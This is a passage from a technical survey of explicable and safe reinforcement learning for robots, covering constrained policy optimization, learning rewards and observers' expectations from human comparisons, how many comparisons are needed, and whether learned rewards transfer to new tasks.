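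Because the straight lines are only approximations, the new policy may still break a limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess over limit i is at most

√(2ε) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choices change the expected cost on average. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and A = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, which is no help if the limit is 2.5.

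In their experiments, the method stayed much closer to the limits than this. They trained simulated robots to run in a circle or collect apples without entering unsafe areas or touching bombs. The costs generally settled near their limits, while a rival method that gradually adjusted its penalties overshot more often. Fixed penalties worked badly for a four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, it ignored the limit, and with a weight of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Hanni and colleagues cite this sensitivity as one reason for preferring limits to weights.

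Sometimes the policy is so far over a limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back within the limit. Achiam and colleagues then use a recovery step, which ignores the objective and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows. Before accepting any update, the program tries shorter versions of the step until the estimated costs look acceptable.

With two limits, recovery can be awkward because an agent can often reduce its safety cost by standing still, which also reduces its return. There may be no policy that satisfies both limits. Suppose crossing the ice has a 5% chance of causing a safety cost of 1, the sand has no such risk, and the limit is 0.02. The agent can then take the ice on at most 40% of its runs. Its highest possible expected return is 7.4, so it cannot reach a floor of 8. No algorithm can meet both limits in this case, so the designer has to either lower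 the floor or accept more risk.

The limits also apply only on average. With a limit of 2.5, an agent may have no safety cost on 99 runs and a cost of 250 on the next. A limit of zero is stricter because costs are never negative, so a positive cost on any run puts the average over the limit. But the program estimates the average from a sample, so it can miss rare accidents. If an accident happens once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 100 runs will contain no accident about 90% of the time.

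Hanni and colleagues chose constrained policy optimization partly because it is designed to keep the agent safe while it learns. Its theory assumes that the agent starts with a policy that already satisfies the limits, which an untrained agent may not have. Hanni and colleagues note that newer methods based on it could replace it. *Embedding Safety into RL*, for example, reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, and reports fewer violations in its experiments.

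### Two simulated tasks and a robot arm

Hanni and colleagues tested SEPS on a physical robot and on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for studying safe reinforcement learning. They report that SEPS found explicable policies within the safety limits.

In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards and boxes. The user believes the boxes are fragile but does not know about the hazards, so she expects the robot to steer around the boxes but not the hazards. An agent that optimized only for her expectations would have no reason to avoid the hazards, while one that optimized only for its task might push through the boxes. PointGoal therefore tests both parts of the method, since the surrogate reward has to protect the boxes and the safety limit has to keep the robot out of the hazards.

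In PointButton, the robot has to press the correct button. Hanni and colleagues also used this task for ablations, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes, and tried safety limits of 0.0 and 2.5. The choice of limit can affect explicability as well as safety. Under a limit of 2.5, the agent may cut through a dangerous area if the user expects a direct route. Under a limit of 0.0, it has to go around, even when a brief crossing would add little risk and surprise the user less.

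The physical robot, a UR5 industrial arm, had to put down a cup. With SEPS, it first pushed a glass aside, much as the earlier napkin robot moved the vase. The napkin robot had only a single bound on its return, so a tipped vase could count as an acceptable loss of return. SEPS can measure the risk of tipping the glass separately and limit it, so efficiency elsewhere in the task cannot make up for a higher risk of spilling.

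These experiments test the policy search but not the learning of expectations, because Hanni and colleagues assumed that the surrogate reward was already available. They suggest that a later system could learn it from a noisily rational user, as EPS does. A learned surrogate would contain errors, and SEPS searches for the policy with the highest surrogate reward within the limits. If the network mistakenly gave high values to an odd manoeuvre that no rater had judged, the agent would be rewarded for repeating it as long as its return stayed above the floor. The limits would keep this behaviour safe and moderately efficient but would not make it explicable.

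Learning the surrogate during training might also require a lot of interaction with the environment. Unlike the soft actor-critic algorithm in EPS, constrained policy optimization does not reuse old experience, so the agent has to keep collecting new experience as its policy changes, which is slow on a physical arm but not in a simulator.

### Asking people for their reasons

SEPS needs someone to write down the safety costs. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that learns about safety from human feedback instead. A person says which of two clips is better and whether either shows something unsafe. DROPJ sets no explicit limits, and it trains the agent without letting it act in the real environment.

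They tested it on a racing game, which stood in for the real world. They trained a neural network on 600 recorded drives, some with mistakes, to simulate the game. A person then drove in this simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, deliberately visiting unsafe places as well as safe ones. The program cut pairs of clips from these drives and presented questions about them. To plan the car's route, the program tried many sequences of actions in the simulator and chose the one with the highest learned reward.

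The person's reason for choosing a clip determines its label in the cross-entropy loss. If only one clip is safe, that clip gets a label of 1. If both are safe and the person prefers one, for instance because the car gets further, the preferred clip gets 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the preferred clip's summed reward is higher by log 3 (about 1.1). For a label of 1, widening the gap in favor of the safe clip always lowers the loss. When the network assigns both choices equal probability, a label of 1 also changes the predicted scores twice as strongly as a label of 0.75.

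This shows that safety answers have more influence on training, though Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a proof that the learned reward gives priority to safety. The car still adds up rewards along its route, so a large enough gain in speed could outweigh a short excursion onto the grass. The weights also need tuning, as λ does. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the researchers lowered the label for avoiding potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98. The car then almost never drove on the grass but hit potholes and other cars more often. This small change matters because the reward gap that best fits a label of 0.98 is 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no upper limit on the gap.

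Safety concerns also cannot always be handled separately. When the researchers gave collisions less weight, other cars knocked the agent's car into potholes more often, even though the weight for potholes had not changed.

In the simpler game, the best model used 500 questions, which took about 66 minutes to answer. Each answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 for the same comparisons without safety questions. The car trained with reasons drove on the grass significantly less than the car trained on plain preferences (p = 0.02), but it also earned a significantly lower return (p = 0.006). The car trained with reasons slowed down for bends where the other car sometimes spun off the road. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps before it reached its best performance.

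These p-values come from ten test drives with the best trained model for each method, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary with other training runs or other people. When a second person answered the questions for the car trained with reasons, the resulting car again stayed off the grass entirely and had a similar return. Among the questions both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of those about unsafe clips and 23% of those about safe clips.

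The researchers also made some answers wrong on purpose. The car trained with reasons still did fairly well when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it no longer drove safely when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

This weakness matters for explicable behaviour because the observer may be systematically wrong about danger. The user in PointGoal would always call the hazards safe and damage to the boxes unsafe. A car trained on her reasons would avoid harmless objects and drive into real hazards. Safety limits written by someone who knows the true dynamics avoid this problem.

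Raters' reasons could still help in learning the surrogate reward, which mixes what people believe with what they want. If raters explained why they found a clip unexpected, the program could send any worries about danger to the designer to check against the true dynamics, and use only the remaining answers to learn what raters expect.

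## How many comparisons are needed

The studies of explicable policy search do not report how many comparisons it takes. The algorithm in Gong and Zhang's appendix stops asking after "a predefined number of sample pairs", but they neither state this number nor plot explicability against the amount of feedback. Gong's dissertation lists the number of human responses needed as an open question, along with how often an agent should ask and how to allow for tired raters. Hanni and colleagues assumed a finished surrogate reward, so their work on SEPS adds no evidence on this question. The closest figure is the 800 comparisons that PrefBias needed in two simple navigation tasks, all answered by a program.

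The driving study gives a rough upper limit. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds per comparison in their racing game. At that pace, each participant could make about 160 comparisons in the 20-minute task, and the 14 valid participants could make about 2,300 together. The real number must be lower, because the 20 minutes also covered the instructions, the importance ratings and the question about brakes. The car apparently learned from everyone's answers at once, but Gong and Zhang also have in mind a car that adapts to its owner, who would have to answer all the questions alone.

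### What one answer reveals

The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to estimate the number from first principles. Suppose two segments differ by 1 in a single feature, such as the number of steps near a pit, and w is the effect of this feature on how expected a segment is. The rater then picks the more expected segment with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). Each answer carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number. After N answers, the standard error of the estimate of w is about

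1 / √(N · p(1 − p)).

The table shows how many answers are needed to bring the standard error down to 0.1. The last column adds the assumption, from Christiano and colleagues, that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

| True weight w | Probability of the likelier answer | Comparisons needed | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 400 | 490 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 510 | 660 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 2,100 | 4,700 |

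More comparisons are needed when the questions are lopsided, because the program could have predicted most of the answers. Occasional slips raise the number further, since a surprising answer might be a slip instead of evidence about w. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

The precision an agent needs depends on how it uses the estimate. Suppose the true gap in expectedness between a route over sand and one over ice is 1. Eleven comparisons are enough to tell which route a rater finds more expected, because the majority answer is then right 95% of the time. Measuring the gap to within about 10% takes 510 comparisons. An EPS agent needs the size of the gap because it weighs the gap against reward, and a 10% error shifts the λ at which it changes route by about 10%. A SEPS agent choosing between only two routes needs just their order, so it might need far fewer comparisons.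 If there are more routes, a SEPS agent also needs the sizes of the gaps, because it may have to mix several routes to stay above its floor.

The number of comparisons needed also grows with the variety of situations. EPS models the surrogate reward with a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which can give every place and every action its own value. If the reward were instead a weighted sum of a few features, and every pair of clips differed in all of them, each answer would help to estimate all the weights. But if a 7 × 7 grid needs a separate value for each of its 49 cells, and the two clips in a pair pass through six cells between them, it takes about 3,300 comparisons for each cell to appear in 400. A network that assigns similar values to neighbouring cells needs fewer, though it may blur the edge of a pit, where the observer's expectations change most abruptly.

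### Choosing better questions

A program can save answers by asking only useful questions. A common rule is to choose the pair with the highest information gain,

I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

which is the amount by which the program expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. H is the entropy, measured here in bits, and a choice between two clips can never yield more than one bit.

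Suppose a program assigns a 50% probability to the observer expecting the agent to keep away from the pit. If she does expect this, she would pick a clip of a detour over a clip of the short route 90% of the time. If she does not, she would pick the detour 10% of the time. Her answer therefore provides 0.53 bits of information on average. With two almost identical detours, she would pick each one 50% of the time whatever she expects, so the information gain is zero and the program does not show her that pair.

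Even perfectly chosen pairs of clips leave many comparisons to make. If two clips differ by d in the feature, an answer carries d² · p(1 − p) of information about w, where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first clip. A larger difference increases d² but makes the answer more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). The information is greatest when the likelier answer has a probability of about 92%. Even then, measuring w to within 10% takes about 230 answers, using pairs that differ only in this feature. A selection rule also cannot correct raters who misread the question, or show them a kind of behaviour that the agent has never produced.

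In experiments, selecting which pairs to compare has only modestly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Gong found little difference between four selection rules, and Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped on a difficult task but not on simple ones.

Larger reductions are possible when the robot can roughly identify what it is uncertain about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to carry coffee past a laptop. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies, the person was probably attending to the cup, but she may or may not care about the laptop. The robot therefore tells her that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

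Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations per task. When the robot named the feature, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. They made the reward worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without any explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. The effects were small, but naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001).

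A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights close to zero. The information gain is then highest for clips that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this method achieved 30.8% more reward than standard active learning after four comparisons, its largest lead, 13.0% more after five, and 11.3% more after ten.

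In the accompanying study, 12 people answered ten comparisons for each task. Both the better starting point and a sentence naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. The sentence also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a robot would normally have to infer. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, so participants did not have to consult their own expectations.

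Ten comparisons were enough because the robot started with examples of good behaviour and only had to learn how to weigh a short list of features. EPS starts with neither the examples nor the list. A designer could list features that describe people's expectations, such as distance to the pit or time spent on ice, but the surrogate could then represent only the expectations the designer had thought of.

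### Getting more from each answer

Other methods try to learn more from each answer. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons from a person. In 2021, Lee and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed with PEBBLE, which relabels old experience and trains the agent before the first question. During this pretraining, the agent receives a reward for reaching as many different states as possible. Without pretraining, the first clips show a robot flailing about, and a rater's choice between them reveals little about what the rater wants.

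With 1,400 answers from a synthetic rater, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. The researchers also taught agents new behaviours by giving 50 to 200 answers themselves, which took at most an hour. They knew exactly what they wanted to see, so ordinary users may well need more.

Pretraining could help EPS for a different reason. An EPS agent has an engineered reward from the start, so it doesn't act aimlessly for long, but it may soon settle on its most efficient route. Most of its clips would then show that route, and the rater would have few chances to say she expected another. An agent that had first explored widely could show her clips of both ice and sand.

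*Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) combines exploration with human demonstrations. The robot learns to move among people from comparisons that are meant to capture "human comfort and expectation". Ten people walked with a physical robot to judge the results. This is one of the few applications close to explicability, but it puts comfort and expectation into a single reward. A robot that keeps a wide distance might be comfortable to walk beside and still behave unexpectedly.

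The smallest counts come from methods that let a program label most of the pairs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten labelled pairs and adds program-labelled ones, 10,000 for locomotion tasks or 50,000 for a robot arm. A large model trained on videos of human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar lists. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the smallest total difference between matched items, then determines how strongly each unlabelled clip corresponds to each labelled one.

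For example, suppose a rater preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to label clips C and D. The matching gives C a weight of 0.4 with A and 0.1 with B, and gives D a weight of 0.1 with A and 0.4 with B. The evidence for C is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. A perfect match would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the program labels C as preferred with a score of 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 out of 1. It discards pairs whose score is too low. Luu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when labels are scarce, and in two tasks with a real robot they used five and ten human labels.

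Ten answers contain at most ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The thousands of added labels add no information from the rater, only the assumption that she judges similar-looking clips alike. This assumption is plausible for expectations because they can depend on appearance. The robot that stacked heavy and light blocks surprised people because the blocks looked the same, and a program that judged the clips by appearance would have made the same mistake. The assumption fails when an observer's belief comes from outside the clip, as it did for the participants who had read that the ground in the elf's maze was slippery.

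Synthetic raters produce many of the low counts in this field. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences replaces people with a program that knows the true reward, because real answers cost too much. The main counts are as follows:

| Study | Who answered | Comparisons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Program | 1,400 | Match training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks |
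| Luu and colleagues | Program | 10, plus 10,000 to 50,000 machine-labelled pairs | Locomotion and robot-arm tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | The researchers | 50 to 200 | Teach new behaviours |
| Luu and colleagues | People | 5 and 10, plus machine-labelled pairs | Two tasks with a real robot |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people | 10 per task | Complete a reward that the robot partly knows |

None of these studies asked people what they expected. Their results show what good methods can achieve when people judge quality, but comparisons based on expectations could be harder or easier.

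### When accurate predictions are not enough

The network's accuracy in predicting new answers can be a misleading sign that a designer has collected enough of them, as *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows. In its experiments, a planner tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest learned reward, so a harder search finds sequences that the network rates more highly. With 500 synthetic labels for opening a drawer, harder search lowered the true return from 707 to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the return from 899 to 948. But when the arm had to slide a plate, harder search lowered the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 labels.

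The network trained on human labels was the worst to plan with, even though it predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy, better than any other network in the study. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs for which the raters made a choice, but in planning, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this problem because the held-out pairs show the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs, while a planner searches for whatever the network overrates, including behaviour that no rater has seen.

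SEPS can fail in the same way within its limits. The engineered reward partly protects EPS because it also influences the agent, though less as λ grows. Asking for new comparisons during training helps both methods. A useful count for explicable policy search would therefore be how many answers it takes before people find the resulting behaviour expected, not how many it takes before the network predicts their choices.

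### Asking the right question

More answers reduce random error, but they cannot correct for people who answer a different question. In the lottery example, the belief that one ticket in a thousand wins corresponds to a gap of 6.9 in the surrogate reward. If one rater in five picks the better clip instead, only 80% of the answers favour the losing clip, and the fitted gap is 1.4, even with a million answers.

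Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the wording had little effect on people's answers. Training people to judge clips by a given standard changed the answers significantly, as did showing them the quantities on which that standard depends. Training therefore seems worthwhile for expectation comparisons as well. It could use examples like the lottery ticket, where anyone who calls the winning clip more expected has misunderstood. If training reduced the share of raters who make this mistake from one in five to one in twenty, the fitted gap would rise from 1.4 to 2.9.

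The training should explain the question without teaching raters about the robot. Someone who learns during practice that the agent copes well with ice no longer has the false belief that EPS is supposed to accommodate. Hints like those of Merker and colleagues carry a similar risk, because asking raters to watch how close the agent gets to the pit may make them worry about a pit they would otherwise have ignored. That is harmless if the aim is to learn what people want on reflection, but an observer's expectations also depend on what she overlooks.

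### Language models as raters

The number of comparisons would hardly matter if a language model could answer in place of people. Models already do this for ordinary preferences. *SPEAR* (2026) trains robot arms on the choices of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Some pairs look too similar for the model to judge, so the program predicts how likely the model is to answer and multiplies the question's expected information by this probability. A question expected to give 0.5 bits with a 40% chance of an answer therefore scores 0.2, lower than the 0.27 for a question expected to give 0.3 bits with a 90% chance. Luu and colleagues caution that rewards taken directly from such models are often noisy and inconsistent, and that asking the models for feedback works only with carefully written prompts.

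Expectation comparisons also require the model to predict what a particular observer believes. *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this by describing robot behaviour in five domains and asking language models how a human observer would perceive it, including whether she would find it explicable. A study with people confirmed that humans could answer these questions. The models also did very well on the original descriptions, but their answers became unreliable when the researchers made trivial or irrelevant changes. The researchers concluded that the models did not really track what an observer believes.

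Today's models are much more capable and may well pass these tests, but knowing more does not necessarily make a model a better stand-in for a mistaken observer. In the driving study, a model that knows how slippery sleet is might have chosen the clip in which the car barely slows down. That choice would have been correct for the road, but it would not have matched what most participants chose. The designer can tell the model what the observer believes only if the designer already knows, and the comparisons were meant to find that out.

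Collecting more answers easily makes up for a model's random mistakes. If the model agrees with people 80% of the time and its errors are random, about 2.8 of its answers provide as much information as one human answer on evenly balanced questions. But if it consistently fails to reflect people's false beliefs, more answers only make the program more confident in the wrong surrogate reward. A designer can check for this by comparing the model's answers with about 250 human comparisons, enough to measure the rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points. These comparisons should come from situations where people are likely to be wrong about the agent, because a model could agree with people almost everywhere else and still miss every false belief.

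## Whether learned expectations carry over to new tasks

People would need to make far fewer expectation comparisons per task if a surrogate reward learned in one task could be reused in others. How well the reward carries over depends on what has changed: the dynamics, the goal, the person watching, or what that person has learned by watching.

The surrogate reward u_H combines the observer's belief about the dynamics with her expected policy, and only the expected policy depends on the goal.

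| What changes | Her belief about the dynamics | Her expected policy | Tests of EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics, without her knowledge | Stays the same | Stays the same | Possibly the sand tasks and the driving study |
| The goal | Stays the same | Changes | None |
| The person | May differ | May differ | The driving study, indirectly |
| Her experience of the agent | Changes | Changes | None |

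The two sand tasks have the same layout and false belief but different true dynamics. Gong and Zhang show one picture of the learned surrogate for both tasks but do not say whether they trained it once and reused it. The driving study tests changed dynamics only if its appendix is right that participants compared clips from a regular road. One group of people trained the car and another rated it, but the ratings do not show whether the two groups had the same expectations.

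Gong and Zhang also write that EPS can generate novel behaviours "unseen in the training scenarios", such as the detours around the pit. The agent found these detours by weighing two rewards against each other in the same task the rater had judged, so they do not show whether the rater's answers carry over to a different task. SEPS does not test this either, because Hanni and colleagues assumed a finished surrogate reward.

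### Changed dynamics

If the wind picks up and the observer on the ground does not notice, she still expects the drone to fly straight. Her belief and expected policy have not changed, so in theory u_H needs no correction.

The network that EPS trains is less robust, because at best it learns the average of u_H over the outcomes that occurred in training. In the earlier choice between ice and sand, this average is −1.21 for sand, partly because the agent gets stuck on 40% of its crossings. If better tyres reduce that rate to 20%, the observer has no reason to change her mind, because she always thought the agent coped with sand. The correct average rises to −0.77, and the agent should switch from ice to sand at a λ of 0.82. With the old average it switches only at 1.07, because the surrogate's penalty still reflects the earlier, higher rate of surprises. A network that also received the next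 state could avoid this error.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a closely related problem for rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. If Φ assigns any number to each state, then

r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as r alone, because the agent gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it again on leaving. Demonstrations therefore cannot show which of these rewards the expert had in mind.

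A learned reward that depends only on the state and action can mislead an agent when the environment changes, because it still includes the bonus for wherever the action used to lead. Suppose moving forward from a spot with Φ = 0 led to a passage with Φ = 5, and someone then builds a wall across the passage. An agent that pushes against the wall stays where it is but collects the bonus every time.

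Fu and colleagues prove that a reward must depend only on the state to be right under all possible dynamics. They also prove a converse for when the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state. If the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics, and the agent's possible moves connect the states sufficiently, the two rewards differ by at most a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the restriction to state-only rewards.

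The experimental results are consistent with the theory. In random worlds with 16 states and four actions, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour after the researchers changed the dynamics. The version that also used actions did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze, the researchers moved a wall so that the agent had to go around it on the right instead of the left. Only the agent with the state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the others tried to take the old path.

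In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues learned a state-only reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on the learned reward, the disabled robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5, and a policy copied from the healthy robot scored −58.8. The learned reward was therefore good enough for the disabled robot to find a new way of moving, but the robot scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

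If the reward is not restricted to states, Fu and colleagues' method learns the logarithm of the expert's policy. They call this reward "entangled" because the value it assigns to each action depends on what the expert would have done in the original world. u_H is also entangled in this sense, since it contains the logarithm of the expected policy.

For explicability, however, a designer sometimes wants the surrogate reward u_H to keep favoring the old path after a wall moves. An observer who did not see the wall move still expects the agent to take that path, so the old u_H matches her expectations. EPS also has an engineered reward to get the agent to its goal. If the observer did see the wall move, she expects the new path and the old u_H is wrong. A designer therefore needs to know whether the observer has noticed the change before reusing a surrogate reward.

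### A new goal

Suppose a robot has to reach the left end of a corridor. At every step, people expect it to go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Both moves always succeed, so u_H is log 0.9 = −0.11 for "left" and log 0.1 = −2.30 for "right".

The designer then moves the goal to the right end and tells everyone. People now expect "right" with probability 0.9, but its value under the old u_H is still 2.20 below that of "left". With λ = 2, each step towards the goal incurs a penalty of 4.39 points. A correct surrogate would give a bonus of the same size, so the total error is 8.79 points per step. Over 23 steps the penalty adds up to 101 points, enough to cancel the reward for reaching the goal in Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks.

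The minimum return in SEPS would force the agent to complete enough of the new task, but within that limit the agent would still behave as much as possible as if the goal were on the left. More comparisons from the old task would not help, since they would only make the surrogate more accurate for the old goal. Restricting the surrogate to states would not help either, because it would then assign high values to the left half of the corridor instead of to moves to the left.

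Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that a reward of this kind can work very well in the task it came from. The advantage of an action is its long-run value minus the value of the best action in the same state. If the best action is worth 90 points and another is worth 84, their advantages are 0 and −6. When raters judge clips by regret but the program assumes that they add up rewards, the program learns an approximation of the advantage and uses it as a reward.

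Knox and colleagues prove that mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless if the program learns the advantage exactly. The best action in every state then has a reward of zero and all others have negative rewards, so an agent that always takes the best action cannot improve its total. They also tested imperfectly learned advantages, using synthetic preferences in 90 small grid worlds. One agent took the action with the highest advantage, and the other treated the advantage as a reward and planned ahead. The two agents' returns differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs.

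The expected policy has the same mathematical form. For a noisily rational observer, log π_H is an advantage calculated with her reward, her beliefs and the goal she has in mind. A surrogate can therefore work well in its original task even though it captures where people expect the agent to turn but not why. Knox and colleagues did not test their learned functions in new tasks, but they mention one possible reason to learn a true reward instead, which is that it may generalise better when the dynamics change.

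The 75 exceptions matter for tasks of different lengths, where an unknown constant in the learned values can give walking in a circle a positive total reward. An agent that plans ahead then keeps circling and never finishes. In 73 of the 75 runs, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, when nothing more happens and the reward is zero. In 30 random grid worlds, this moved the learned value of the best action in each state closer to zero, but not to zero.

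The same trick might determine the unknown constant in EPS. Once the task is over, the observer is certain that nothing more will happen, and the logarithm of a probability of 1 is 0. Steps after the end of the task would therefore have a known u_H of 0, and the program could compare all other steps with them. This would make it safer to reuse the surrogate in a task with longer or shorter routes, but it would not correct the direction in the corridor.

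### Learning the belief on its own

If the program had separate models of the observer's belief and reward, it could recompute the policy she expects for each new goal. In the corridor, it would predict that an observer who thinks the robot moves reliably now expects it to go right. But learning both from the same feedback involves the same ambiguity as in GeReL and PrefBias.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid much of this ambiguity by starting with tasks in which the person's goal is known. They observe her actions and look for the belief about the dynamics that makes those actions most sensible. For each known task i, they assume that

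π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_i(s, a)), where Q_i(s, a) = E[R_i(s, a, s′) + γ · V_i(s′)].

R_i is the known reward, V_i is the value of continuing from the next state, and E is the average over the next states the person believes possible. Each task has its own Q_i, but the same belief has to explain her actions in all of them.

Several tasks are essential because, with only one, the program can explain any action by assuming the person thought it would lead straight to the goal. When the goals are in different corners, this assumption soon fails, because the same key cannot lead to all of them.

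In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid where any cell could be the goal, a synthetic user had the controls mixed up. The program recovered the user's belief about the controls more accurately as the number of training tasks grew. It did worse when the user mixed them up differently in every cell, because what it learned in one cell did not apply to others. In another simulation, the user ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target. The program correctly inferred that the user thought the keys set the speed directly, when they changed it gradually.

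The researchers then used a learned belief to infer unknown rewards from a misguided user's actions in ten randomly chosen tasks. This worked much better than assuming that the user knew the true dynamics, and much better than a version of SERD that learned the reward and the belief at the same time. This is good evidence for learning the belief first, though the users were simulated.

Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The game had nine landing sites, and each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in varying order. The learned belief corresponded to a slower game than the real one. When a player pressed a key, the program estimated what she expected to happen and chose the action most likely to produce it. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly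 less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The study tests whether a belief learned from some people carries over to others, because the program helped each participant with a model fitted to the unassisted play of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues then fitted a model to each participant's own play and found that it matched the earlier model. The study does not show that the belief carries over to new goals, because all nine landing sites were among the training tasks.

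Some of the improvement may have had little to do with beliefs. The program chose from 100 random settings of the game's physics, and the setting for speed mattered far more than the others. With help, the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, which would probably make landing easier for anyone.

A designer could adapt this approach to EPS by asking the observer to steer the agent herself towards several known goals. However, her belief about an agent she controls may differ from her belief about one that acts on its own. Practice could also teach her how the agent really moves, replacing the belief the designer wanted to measure.

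### A new observer

Combining several people's answers can hide their expectations. Suppose half of the raters expect the robot to go left with probability 0.9, and the other half expect it to go right with probability 0.9. Together they choose each direction half the time, so the fitted gap is zero even though every rater has a strong expectation. When most raters agree, a pooled surrogate can still be wrong for someone who disagrees. Two participants in the driving study did not expect good brakes on sleet. If one of them bought the car, it would brake first to satisfy an expectation she does not have.

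Learning each owner's expectations from scratch would take many comparisons. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses comparisons from old tasks to reduce the number needed for a new one. Its method looks for initial weights from which a reward network can learn any of the old tasks in a few training steps. For a new task, it trains the network from those weights on the new comparisons. Whenever more comparisons arrive, it returns to the initial weights and fits all the new task's comparisons again, so that training on the early ones alone has no lasting effect.

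The method learned its starting point from ten simulated robot-arm tasks and was tested on six others, using synthetic answers. It solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time with one twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that reduced number.

The method also worked with human answers in four simulated tasks, but people often saw no difference within the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and showed them more randomly chosen pairs.

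On a physical robot arm, they tested behaviour learned in simulation from synthetic answers:

| Task and goal | Average distance from goal, pretrained | Average distance from goal, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, goal 1 | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, goal 1 | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Expectations learned from earlier tasks can also be wrong for a new one. When people taught the robot to close a door, PEBBLE made reasonable progress because slamming the arm into the door was enough, whereas the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would be better for a task very different from the earlier ones. For the same reason, a surrogate pretrained on people who fear ice might adapt slowly to someone who does not.

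Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, use only ten comparisons per new task. Their method, ANOLE, first trains an agent on many tasks and represents each task by a short list of numbers. For a new task, it draws a pool of candidate lists and predicts how a rater would answer if each candidate represented the task. It then asks questions on which these predictions differ and picks the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions.

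A program that discarded a candidate after one wrong prediction could lose the right one because of a single slip. ANOLE instead gives every candidate a score equal to the number of ways in which the remaining answers could still contain no more than the permitted number of errors. With ten questions and up to two errors, the score starts at

1 + 10 + 45 = 56,

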